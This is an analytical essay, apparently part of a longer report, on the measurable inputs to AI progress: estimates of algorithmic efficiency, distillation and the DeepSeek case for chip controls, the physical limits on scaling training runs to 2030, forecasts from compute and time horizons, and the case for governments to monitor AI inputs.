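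Using AI systems as researchers also changes who can limit the supply of research labour. Companies compete for human researchers with pay, and governments influence where they live through visas and exit rules, but researchers decide for themselves whether to accept an offer. The supply of AI researchers depends on chips, and therefore on TSMC's capacity, memory makers and export licences. China now has more NeurIPS authors than the United States but far fewer advanced chips, so it would find it harder to supplement its human researchers with AI ones. The American rule on rented chips also limits how much of the chip gap Chinese companies can fill abroad.

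## Can better algorithms be counted or controlled as an input?

An analyst can count chips and researchers, at least in principle, but ideas have no unit. Researchers therefore measure algorithmic progress by how far the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls. If a result cost 10²⁶ FLOP and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, then two years later the same result costs

$$\frac{10^{26}}{3^2} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

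At tenfold a year it would cost 10²⁴. Published estimates include both of these rates and some much higher ones.

### Progress as a residual

The most direct method is to retrain old and new models and compare them. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) did this for image classifiers and found that by 2019, matching AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, took 44 times less compute, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. But Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that the measured gain depends on the performance target. Better algorithms seem to have added little if the target is easy enough for an early model to reach with a little more compute, but nearly all the progress is attributed to them if the target is so hard that the early model might never reach it.

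Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, instead fitted a formula to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from the formula for training loss in the first section and let time stretch the parameters and the data:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{A}{(N e^{at})^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(D e^{bt})^{\beta}}$$

$N$ and $D$ are again the parameters and the text, and $t$ is the time in years. The rates $a$ and $b$ describe how quickly better methods make each parameter and each token more effective. Compute is proportional to $N \times D$, so the compute needed for a given loss falls by a factor of $e^{a+b}$ a year. In the preferred version of the model, the compute needed halves every 8.4 months, or falls 2.7-fold a year, which people usually round to threefold. The 95 per cent interval runs from 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold, close to the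 range that Bengio and colleagues give.

This formula does not measure algorithms directly. Its time term captures any improvement in the models that their size and the amount of text do not explain, which economists call a residual. The residual includes the effects of new designs and cleaner data, as well as errors in the other numbers.

The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill shows in *Selection bias in observational estimates of algorithmic progress* that this assumption can greatly distort the estimate. If the developers with the best algorithms also train the largest models, the estimate is too low, and if they train smaller ones, it is too high.

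### Why the estimates differ so much

Later estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applied the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI's newsletter piece *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports the paper's main result as sixfold a year, and tenfold from a more direct comparison of models. The newsletter's own best guess, covering all stages of training, is tenfold, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to 50-fold.

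The highest estimates come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) tracks the decline between 2023 and 2025 in the least compute needed to reach each of a series of scores on a benchmark index. The median rate of decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

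| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute | Cost after two years of a 10²⁶ FLOP result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 6- to 10-fold | 2.8 × 10²⁴ to 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Scher | Catching up, all stages, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 3.9 × 10²³ to 2.8 × 10²² |

The first and last rows measure different things. Scher asks how little compute a follower needs to match a model that already exists. The follower knows that the target is reachable and can train on the leader's outputs, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of a larger model's performance with 3 per cent of its training compute. Distillation looks like a huge gain in efficiency because the follower's total leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, but it wouldn't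 help a leader that has no model to copy.

The later estimates also include some gains made after pretraining, which the 2024 estimate leaves out. Epoch AI estimates that the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, brought a roughly tenfold gain on some benchmarks. But models may have improved more on the benchmarks than on the work the benchmarks are meant to represent, which would make progress look faster than it was.

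Small samples also skew the estimates. At one capability level, Scher's data imply a gain of 30,000-fold a year, based on six models released within seven months. Leaving that level out lowers his weighted average from about 60-fold to about 25-fold. Scher doesn't take the 60-fold figure at face value, and expects about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to 200-fold. In the comments on his full post, a critic disputed the method but made a forecast that Scher also thought quite likely, a fall of about 13-fold over a year for one particular score.

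Several people have independently arrived at about threefold, but their agreement is weaker support than it sounds. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three such figures: the estimate by Ho and colleagues, a guess of fourfold by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, and a figure based on the falling price of using open models.

It seems reasonable to guess that the compute needed to match an existing model falls about tenfold a year. None of these numbers is a good measure of how fast the best models would improve if compute stayed fixed.

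### Better algorithms, better data or bigger computers?

Part of the residual comes from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a public training recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on different combinations. Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text helped as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, while replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one helped as much as a 3.7-fold increase.

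Multiplying the two gains gives 44, but changing both together produced a gain of only about 15 times, or 1.57-fold a year, so the two overlap. Patel and Han also warn that small models gain more from clean text than large ones do, and that much research on model design has gone into making larger runs possible. Still, a baseline that measures data in tokens and algorithms by efficiency will count better filtering as an improvement in algorithms.

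Another part of the residual comes from compute itself. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the individual improvements behind the rapid gains that Ho and colleagues had estimated. They changed one component of a small model at a time, and most changes helped less than doubling the compute would have.

The exception was the transformer. Before it, language models often used a design called the LSTM, which reads text one token after another. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Its advantage grew with the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues extended that trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023:

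| Improvement, 2012–2023 | Compute saved at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold |
| Better balance of parameters and data | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold |
| Total | About 3,360-fold |

Only the 2.6-fold gain is the same at every scale. Tadepalli calculates that it comes to about 9 per cent a year over 11 years, and notes that this is far below other measures of progress.

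It is hard to treat algorithms as an input separate from compute. The usual shortcut multiplies the two, so doubling efficiency is worth as much as doubling compute for every developer. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the efficiency gain depends on how much compute a developer uses. By their estimate, someone training with 10¹⁶ FLOP would have gained only about 20-fold from all the improvements since 2012. Measured efficiency would also have kept rising after the transformer was invented, even without any new ideas, because training runs kept getting bigger.

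The measured rate also depends on which older model the analyst uses for comparison. In one of the paper's examples, a series of ever larger modern models improves by 63 per cent a year relative to the LSTM but not at all relative to an ordinary transformer. An efficiency figure in a baseline therefore needs to come with the scale of training and the older model used for comparison.

Compute also helps companies find better algorithms. An improvement that helps only in large runs can look unremarkable in a small test, so a company short of experimental compute may discard it. Limits on compute could therefore slow algorithmic progress, including any progress that AI systems make on their own algorithms.

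The evidence for all this is thin. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the trend has to hold over another five orders of magnitude. The experiments also don't cover the reasoning models and agents that came after 2023. Epoch AI says capabilities have recently kept improving without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does. Some of the residual is probably a separate input, contributing much less than a threefold gain a year.

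### Who can withhold an algorithm?

Nobody can withhold an algorithm once it has been published. Google, for example, has no way to take back the transformer, which its researchers published in 2017.

Frontier developers have since become more secretive. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 omitted the parameter count, training compute and training method, citing competition and safety. If the best methods stay inside a few companies, the efficiency gains available to everyone else will be smaller than the estimates above. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) adds that some innovations work only with one company's combination of models, hardware and software. Smaller developers would then catch up more slowly, but would keep gaining as long as some progress was shared.

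Companies also lose secrets when the people who know them leave. All eight researchers who wrote the transformer paper eventually left Google. In 2024, Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion for a deal with the start-up Character.AI that brought back one of them, Noam Shazeer.

Trade-secret law is mostly useful against people who copy files. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing documents about the company's AI chips and data-centre software. Copying documents leaves a trail, but it is much harder to prove that an engineer used something she remembered, such as which experiments had failed. The law also doesn't stop a rival from finding the same method independently.

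A model's weights, the trained values of its parameters, are easier to guard than algorithms because they are a file. They are also easy to carry, since a trillion parameters stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. In 2023, somebody leaked the weights of Meta's first Llama model about a week after Meta began sharing them with selected researchers. A thief who gets the weights can run the model and adapt it, but doesn't automatically learn how to train the next one. Good security can protect a particular model without protecting the ideas behind it.

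A company can't sell answers and also keep them from its rivals, but it can close suspicious accounts or show less of the model's reasoning. OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding its o1 model's raw reasoning in 2024. Distillation helps a follower approach the leader's level cheaply, but it doesn't by itself take anyone beyond that level.

The lag of open-weight models, which anyone can download, gives a rough idea of how long secrecy lasts. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, compared with its earlier estimate of three months. Public benchmarks may overstate how well open models perform. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make the lag seven or eight months.

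The lag depends on more than how quickly ideas leak. Some open developers may know the methods but lack the chips to use them, and others may have found the methods themselves. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, four months of progress cuts the compute needed to match a given model by only about half. A follower with the new methods still needs the other half, so withholding chips can work even if the methods spread.

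The speed of catching up and the ease of copying also make it harder to regulate AI by training compute, since *The Closing Window* (2026) expects dangerous models to need less compute over time.

### DeepSeek and the chip controls

The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, the following month. Both had open weights. R1 came out about four months after OpenAI's preview of o1 and performed about as well as o1 on several benchmarks. Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent on 27 January 2025, as investors wondered whether AI would need as many chips as they had expected.

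Much of the excitement was about the $5.6 million cost of V3's final training run. DeepSeek's technical report based this figure on 2.788 million H800 chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The number of hours is believable. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To do that in the reported time, the chips would have run at about a third of their peak 16-bit speed, which is normal for a large run.

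The figure was a poor guide to V3's full development cost. The technical report said that it excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. It also left out salaries and what DeepSeek paid for its chips. At the three companies that Denain and Wu compared, final runs accounted for between 9.6 and 22.6 per cent of spending on research and development compute. If V3's run had a share in that range, DeepSeek would have spent between $25 million and $58 million on such compute in total. DeepSeek later put the cost of R1's extra training at $294,000, which added little to the cost of the final runs.

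DeepSeek may also have saved money through distillation, which here means training on the outputs of a rival's model. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of this. DeepSeek later said that it hadn't deliberately trained V3 on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages it collected contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. If so, DeepSeek got some of the benefit of distillation without intending to.

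V3's training compute was less surprising than its price. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released 21 months earlier, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 6.4 times as much. If efficiency triples every year, the compute needed should fall 6.8-fold over that period. The close match is partly luck, because the GPT-4 estimate is very uncertain and V3 was the better model. Epoch AI also finds it less mysterious that DeepSeek came close to o1's performance so quickly if efficiency improves severalfold a year, especially with a lot of distillation.

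People drew opposite lessons for American chip controls. Some concluded that the controls had failed, or even backfired, because a shortage of chips had pushed DeepSeek to become more efficient. Amodei argued the reverse in an essay that January. He wrote that V3 was roughly on the existing trend and that companies use their efficiency gains to train better models, so whoever has the most chips still gets furthest. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so his view calls for some caution. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had also said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money.

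V3 is weak evidence that the controls failed, because Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the original rules and could sell it legally in China until October 2023. It is better evidence that a company with a modest number of good chips can stay within a few months of the leaders. Controls probably can't keep China from having any strong models while ideas and outputs spread this easily, but they have a better chance of preserving a lead. That chance improves if Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale, because a Chinese developer with fewer chips would then also gain less from each algorithm it learned about.

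## What do forecasts of AI progress take from data on inputs?

To forecast AI progress from inputs, a forecaster projects an input such as training compute, estimates what that much compute would do for capability, and carries the uncertainty from both steps into the answer. The projection alone can be badly wrong. In 2018 Dafoe cited an estimate that training compute was doubling every three and a half months. Had that rate held from 2020 to 2026, compute would have grown about 1.6 million-fold. Epoch AI puts the actual growth for frontier language models since 2020 at about fivefold a year, or roughly 16,000-fold over six years, which is a hundredth as much. Even Epoch's 90 per cent interval, from fourfold to sixfold a year, widens to between 256-fold and 1,296-fold over four years.

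Dafoe set two conditions for such forecasts, that the trend can credibly continue and that the input is related to outcomes that matter. The three-and-a-half-month trend failed the first condition. The second is harder to check, because a forecaster could predict a model's training compute exactly and still not know what the model could do.

### What happens if compute growth slows?

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines how slower growth in compute would affect AI capability. It measures capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. This horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The compute that OpenAI used for training and experiments also grew at a steady rate over roughly the same years.

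In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency improves through experiments, and each gain can make the next one harder to find. If experimental compute grows steadily, the extra experiments and the growing difficulty eventually balance, and efficiency grows at a rate proportional to the growth of experimental compute. If training and experimental compute also grow at the same rate as each other, then

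$$g_{\text{horizon}} = \varepsilon\,(1 + r)\,g_{\text{compute}}$$

Each $g$ is a growth rate in logarithms, $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity of the horizon with respect to training compute, and $r$ is how fast algorithmic efficiency grows relative to experimental compute. Compute and the horizon both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, and $r$ is constant in the model, so $\varepsilon$ must have been constant too. If $\varepsilon$ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

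Whitfill and colleagues estimate $\varepsilon$ at 0.454 and take 0.95 for $r$ from earlier work. With compute growing fourfold a year, these values imply that the horizon doubles every 6.8 months, close to what METR measured. Halving the growth rate, to twofold a year, would lengthen the doubling time to 13.6 months.

Whitfill and colleagues leave human researchers out of their main model. In an appendix they add them, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, and find that halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. By the same formula, the cut is 43 per cent if compute had been growing fourfold a year, and 38 per cent if staff also grow 2.5-fold a year, as Epoch's estimates for frontier developers suggest. Human staff therefore make only a modest difference. AI systems that do research could make a much larger one, but the paper assumes that compute,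 not labour, limits research, which rules out a self-sustaining acceleration.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the constant elasticity on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share their algorithms and differ mainly in compute, so their horizons, plotted against compute on logarithmic scales, should lie on a straight line with the same slope in both families. A single slope explained 91 per cent of the variation within groups, and 95 per cent after a correction for how well each developer had balanced parameters and data. But the researchers don't consider the test decisive. They inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks, and the line flattened somewhat for the largest models.

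The same method implies that algorithmic efficiency grew about 3.5-fold a year, which they say closely matches the estimate by Ho and colleagues. But the 95 per cent interval runs from 1.9-fold to 37-fold, which is wide enough to include nearly any published estimate.

The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its compute spending to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. In that projection, compute grows at about its past rate until roughly 2028 and then slows.

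| Milestone | Delay compared with extending the trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, half the time | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, half the time | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80 per cent of the time | 7 years |
| One-week tasks, half the time, if extra compute brings shrinking gains | 7 years |

The slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress they require comes after it begins. The last row assumes that the flattening of the line is real.

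Time horizons have since grown faster than the model allows. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, are around four months. In the model, this could happen only if compute growth had also sped up. Epoch AI's estimates of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute, about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, show no sign of that. Something else must have helped, and new training methods are the obvious candidate.

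The faster pace greatly affects the projected delays. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested in March 2026, at 16 hours or more. If horizons doubled every four months from there, they would reach a working month, about 167 hours, in spring 2027. That is before OpenAI's projected slowdown, so the four-year delay would disappear for that milestone, though not for much longer tasks.

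### Could training runs keep growing until 2030?

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) covers only the first step of a forecast, which is whether an input can keep growing. Training compute was growing about fourfold a year, and Epoch estimated how far each of four possible physical limits would let it grow by 2030.

| Limit | What Epoch expected by 2030 | Largest run this would allow, in FLOP |
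|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents for training | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Little change in how chips communicate | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency is the minimum time a model needs to process one batch of data, since each layer can start only after the previous one finishes. Developers can use bigger batches, but beyond some size this helps very little. A large enough model would then need more batches in sequence than fit into a training run of reasonable length.

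Considering all the limits together, Epoch judged that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. Training compute would reach that level if it grew fourfold each year, and the run would exceed GPT-4's compute by the same factor as GPT-4's exceeded GPT-2's. Epoch expected power to limit training runs first, followed by chips.

Epoch based its power estimate on the largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a cluster needing 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP uses 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, less precise arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 gigawatts.

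Power supply has kept up so far. Amazon's New Carlisle site needs about 1.2 gigawatts including cooling, so a site at the bottom of the single-campus range already exists. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the record for power at one site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, a rate that would take it to 5 gigawatts in mid-2028. But going beyond those ceilings looks harder than it did in 2024. Epoch thought then that developers could get a gas plant built in under two years, while the IEA now puts the wait for turbines at about five years.

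Chip supply has grown towards the upper end of what Epoch AI expected. Epoch had assumed that the number of chips made would rise by 30 to 100 per cent a year and that new chips would improve by 44 per cent a year, so that 1.9 to 2.9 times as much new computing power would be added each year. It now finds that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in early 2026. Epoch had thought a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would require closer to 100 million worldwide, a total that growth of 2.5-fold a year would reach in early 2028.

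Epoch was less accurate about which parts of chip production would run short. It correctly named packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but thought wafers were unlikely to be the main limit, and advanced wafers are now short as well. Packaging capacity grew faster than planned. TSMC's plan for 60 per cent annual growth implied capacity of about 87,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, but industry estimates for that year are about 106,000.

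The limit that data supply places on training runs is untested. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use about 800 trillion tokens, while Xiaomi's Flash model used 48 trillion. Public text might supply 400 trillion, counting reuse, and Epoch expected images and video to add about the same amount. The estimate for images and video assumes that an image or a second of video is worth 22 tokens of text, but Epoch's range for this number is 2 to 290.

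Latency is an even more distant limit, since its lowest ceiling is about 6,000 times the size of the largest known run. Developers may first reach a limit on how long a run can last. Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI, which warns that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Developers could compensate by using more chips.

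At fourfold growth a year from 2024, the largest training run would have reached about 10²⁷ FLOP by late 2026. The largest that Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers disclose little, so larger runs may well exist. If none does, the largest run would have to grow nearly 4.5-fold a year from the end of 2026 to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030.

### Why GPT-5 broke the trend

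OpenAI used to increase training compute about 100-fold with each whole-number GPT model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue the pattern. Instead, OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, and still got a model that was better at many useful tasks, including coding.

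Epoch AI attributes this to post-training, the work done after pretraining, including reinforcement learning. Until about September 2024, most developers used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Then researchers developed reasoning methods that made extra post-training far more useful. In Epoch's illustration, a developer who had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now match the result with $20 million and $2 million, making the final run nine times cheaper.

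OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks OpenAI didn't because it lacked the time, experimental compute or post-training data, and because waiting would have hurt it in competition with Anthropic on coding.

Both of Dafoe's conditions failed here. The best models' training compute fell below its trend, and a given amount of compute suddenly produced much more capability. Even before GPT-5, most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 had used less than three times its training compute. At fivefold annual growth, they would have reached 56 times. The largest training runs did keep growing at about that rate, but they didn't produce the best models, so a forecaster who tracked them would have been tracking the wrong models.

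Epoch expected the break to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training in the illustration above would catch up with pretraining after four months, and after that, developers could expand it only by making the whole run much bigger. Epoch therefore forecast in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra a year later, but the forecast is unconfirmed because Grok 4's training run is still the largest on Epoch's list of key findings.

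Developers have also put more compute into inference, partly because reasoning models work for longer before they answer. Data on training compute leave this out, and a count of chips misses some of it. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Extending the results instead

Many forecasters extrapolate from results such as METR's time horizons instead of using data on inputs. They don't have to guess how much compute will improve models, so GPT-5's smaller training run would not have misled them. But they can't tell from the trend alone when its causes are about to change.

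The AI Futures Project relies heavily on results, including time horizons, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up coding. Revenue is an awkward measure because it reflects what current models can do but also pays for the compute behind the next ones. The coding speedup is closer to what drives further research, though most figures for it are self-reported.

Forecasters who start from data on inputs more often predict a slowdown. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a series on AI and compute, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". *Slowdown After 2028* argues that growth in training compute will become three to four times slower at some point between 2027 and 2029, and that human-written text for training will run out at around the same time. Progress that would take about six years at the pace since ChatGPT might then take 20 to 25.

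An earlier forecast of this kind, *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*, was partly right. It predicted that land, energy and construction times would slow the growth of training runs unless GPT-5 could do research. Construction has continued, and the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's training runs did stop growing for a while, but this happened with GPT-5 itself, and mainly because OpenAI had found a better use for its compute.

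The arithmetic behind the slowdown forecasts still looks sound. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year and the world's computing capacity grows 2.5-fold, the largest run's share of the total doubles every year. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025, so their combined share could double at most twice. Each could also give more of its own compute to a single run, which would delay the slowdown somewhat. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* points out that scaling could then continue only if the whole buildout of computing capacity accelerated, and capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

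Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that all the main trends in AI could continue until 2030, though some who study inputs expect a slowdown before then. The report lists investor sentiment, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and automated research as the most credible reasons the trends might speed up or slow down.

For the next year or so, results seem a safer guide than inputs, as the faster growth in time horizons since 2024 suggests. Forecasters looking further ahead need data on inputs to judge whether the trend in results can continue. Results can also become impossible to measure. METR considers measurements of time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models had reached that level by the spring of 2026.

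### Which forecasts would better records have improved?

Forecasts of GPT-5's training compute would have benefited most from separate figures for pretraining and post-training. In mid-2024 these would have shown that post-training used about 1 per cent of the total, so developers could have increased it 100-fold while only doubling total compute. Forecasters could not have predicted from these figures the reasoning methods that appeared that September, but once the methods appeared, they would have had good reason to doubt that GPT-5 needed 10²⁷ FLOP.

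*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, by Douglas and Verstyuk, used payroll data to set the elasticity of AI output with respect to computing power at 0.2, which was a poor choice. At that value, AI output should double every ten years if computing power doubles every two. Papers and patents roughly fit this over the long run, but benchmark measures doubled every two and a half to three years.

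Douglas and Verstyuk counted all American computing and assumed a constant fraction of it went to AI. But Nvidia's revenue rose from 3 per cent of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 per cent in 2022. They found their model would fit the benchmarks better if computing power had grown as fast as the training compute of milestone AI models. A record of only the computing used for AI would probably have removed much of the error.

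Epoch's 2030 study lacked good information on how developers divide their compute. It assumed that the best-equipped company would have about a third of the power available for AI and could put up to 80 per cent of its share into one run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025 between serving users and research and development. Only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute spending went to final runs in 2024. These yearly averages don't show what share of chips is in use on the day a big run starts, but they are far enough below 80 per cent to matter. Runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP may be physically possible in 2030 but far larger than any developer wants.

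Whitfill and colleagues had to piece together OpenAI's compute from tax filings and Epoch's estimates. Since September 2026, Epoch's series on chip users has covered five developers' total compute for research, training and inference. It shows OpenAI's compute growing about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, with no sign of a change in trend at GPT-5. But the series doesn't separate research from serving users, and Epoch has estimated that training, experiments and inference each take roughly a third of the power that AI uses. Anyone rerunning the slowdown model would still have to guess how much of OpenAI's growth went into research.

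## Why describe the inputs before any decision is named?

Forecasters of GPT-5's training run found out too late which figures they needed. Policymakers can have the same problem. A minister may want to know within a week who could cut off the supply of memory chips, but a good answer may take a year of research. The case for a baseline is that somebody should do that research beforehand, even without knowing who will need it or for what.

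### Dafoe's argument

In a September 2020 essay, Dafoe described the effect of research in two stages. Researchers first produce assets. Those assets later help someone, such as a head of state, a general, a chief executive or an AI researcher, make an important decision well. The assets include technical solutions, insights, competent advisers, and the credibility and connections those advisers need to be heard.

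Dafoe estimated that perhaps 80 per cent of the value of AI governance research lies outside its written answers to specific questions. Researchers become more competent, experts from other fields join them, junior staff get training and jobs, and people with thoughtful views gain authority. Many people judge research only by its written answers, an approach Dafoe called the "product model". He thought it suited well-defined problems, such as developing a COVID-19 vaccine.

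His example was the international control of AI. He predicted that any plan written many years ahead would almost certainly fail, because nobody could foresee the circumstances, but that the people who had tried to write one would understand the problem better and could adapt what they had learned. He still advised most researchers to concentrate on good written work, because the other assets are largely by-products of it.

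The 80 per cent is a personal estimate with no method behind it. For technical research on AI safety, Dafoe guessed that the written product accounts for a larger share of the value, though still less than half. He also thought the product model becomes more appropriate as a problem gets clearer and more urgent. If so, written answers about compute should be relatively more valuable in late 2026 than in 2020, since governments are now writing rules with numerical thresholds. Dafoe pointed out that researchers have an incentive to promise funders concrete answers. But he ran a research centre himself, and his own model suits research centres because, under it, even research that answers nothing can be valuable.

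The estimate also gives no reason to study inputs in particular. Someone who drafts a detailed treaty gains skills and contacts too. If written answers are a fifth of the value of both projects, counting everything else makes both five times as valuable and leaves their ranking unchanged. A baseline is more valuable only if the expertise it builds is useful for more decisions. This seems plausible, since someone who knows the chip supply chain could advise on subsidies, export controls or a treaty, but it is an extra assumption.

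### What the nuclear example shows

Dafoe's main historical example is the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control in 1945 and 1946. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, and his account helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee the need for global control. But the negotiations depended on things nobody could have planned for in 1913, including espionage, disputes over Eastern Europe and the personalities involved.

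The most serious plan was the American Acheson–Lilienthal Report. Dafoe credits it to the technical brilliance of people like Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the project to build the bomb, almost stopped the plan. Bernard Baruch changed it and argued for it badly when he presented the American proposal to the United Nations.

This supports Dafoe's claim that governments need experts whom decision-makers trust and who can adapt to the details of a negotiation. It is much weaker evidence for funding governance research early, because Oppenheimer gained his technical knowledge by building the bomb. The negotiations also failed, so having the right experts wasn't enough.

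Dafoe notes in a footnote that Groves helped convince American decision-makers that their nuclear monopoly would last a long time. He could do this because he controlled the information about the weapons and the world's nuclear supplies. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. An independent baseline record of nuclear supplies might have exposed the mistake earlier, though American policy might not have changed.

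### Should policy wait for clearer questions?

Carrick Flynn, who managed the AI strategy programme at the Future of Humanity Institute, made the stronger claim in 2017 that most concrete policy work had to wait until researchers had separated the main questions, because these were so vague and entangled. He didn't know, for instance, whether governments should set up national AI laboratories or tighten intellectual-property law for machine learning. A wrong choice would be hard to undo, because legislators who have just been persuaded to pass a law seldom pass its opposite.

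Flynn's post is now labeled "No longer endorsed". His argument also underrates the problem that governments act without waiting for researchers. The United States restricted chip exports in 2022 while researchers were still arguing about strategy. And much of a baseline can be described without untangling the strategic questions first. Flynn quoted a draft by Dafoe that compared AI strategy to building a new city, where some researchers would study such things as the price and strength of steel, and counting chips is closer to that kind of work.

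Matthijs Maas's literature review, *Advanced AI Governance* (2023), separates "problem-clarifying" research from work that identifies options or recommends policies. Problem-clarifying research estimates features of the world that determine which policies are necessary or workable, such as where compute and talent are, how fast datasets grow and who controls the chokepoints. Maas does not require policy to wait for this research. He also found more organised literature on the problem than on concrete proposals. If that is still true, a new proposal may be more useful than further description of the inputs.

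### Continuous monitoring by governments

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argued that governments should do much of the measuring themselves. Governments already track inflation and road traffic continuously, but for AI they mostly convened groups of experts, which Whittlestone and Clark considered too slow. Among other things, they proposed monitoring the share of talent, data and compute that each company or other actor controls. Officials would then know whom they might need to regulate and where they could intervene.

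In "Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development", Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark expected data on inputs to give earlier warning in some cases than tests of finished systems. For example, if the compute for some kind of research became ten to a hundred times as expensive, a government could increase its grants so that some academics could still afford it. They predicted that without monitoring, AI products would surprise governments, which would then pass laws in a hurry, while companies would pay for measurements that suited their own interests. They thought monitoring might help even more indirectly, by bringing people who understand AI into government, than through the data it produced. Clark worked at Anthropic, one of the companies such a programme would cover.

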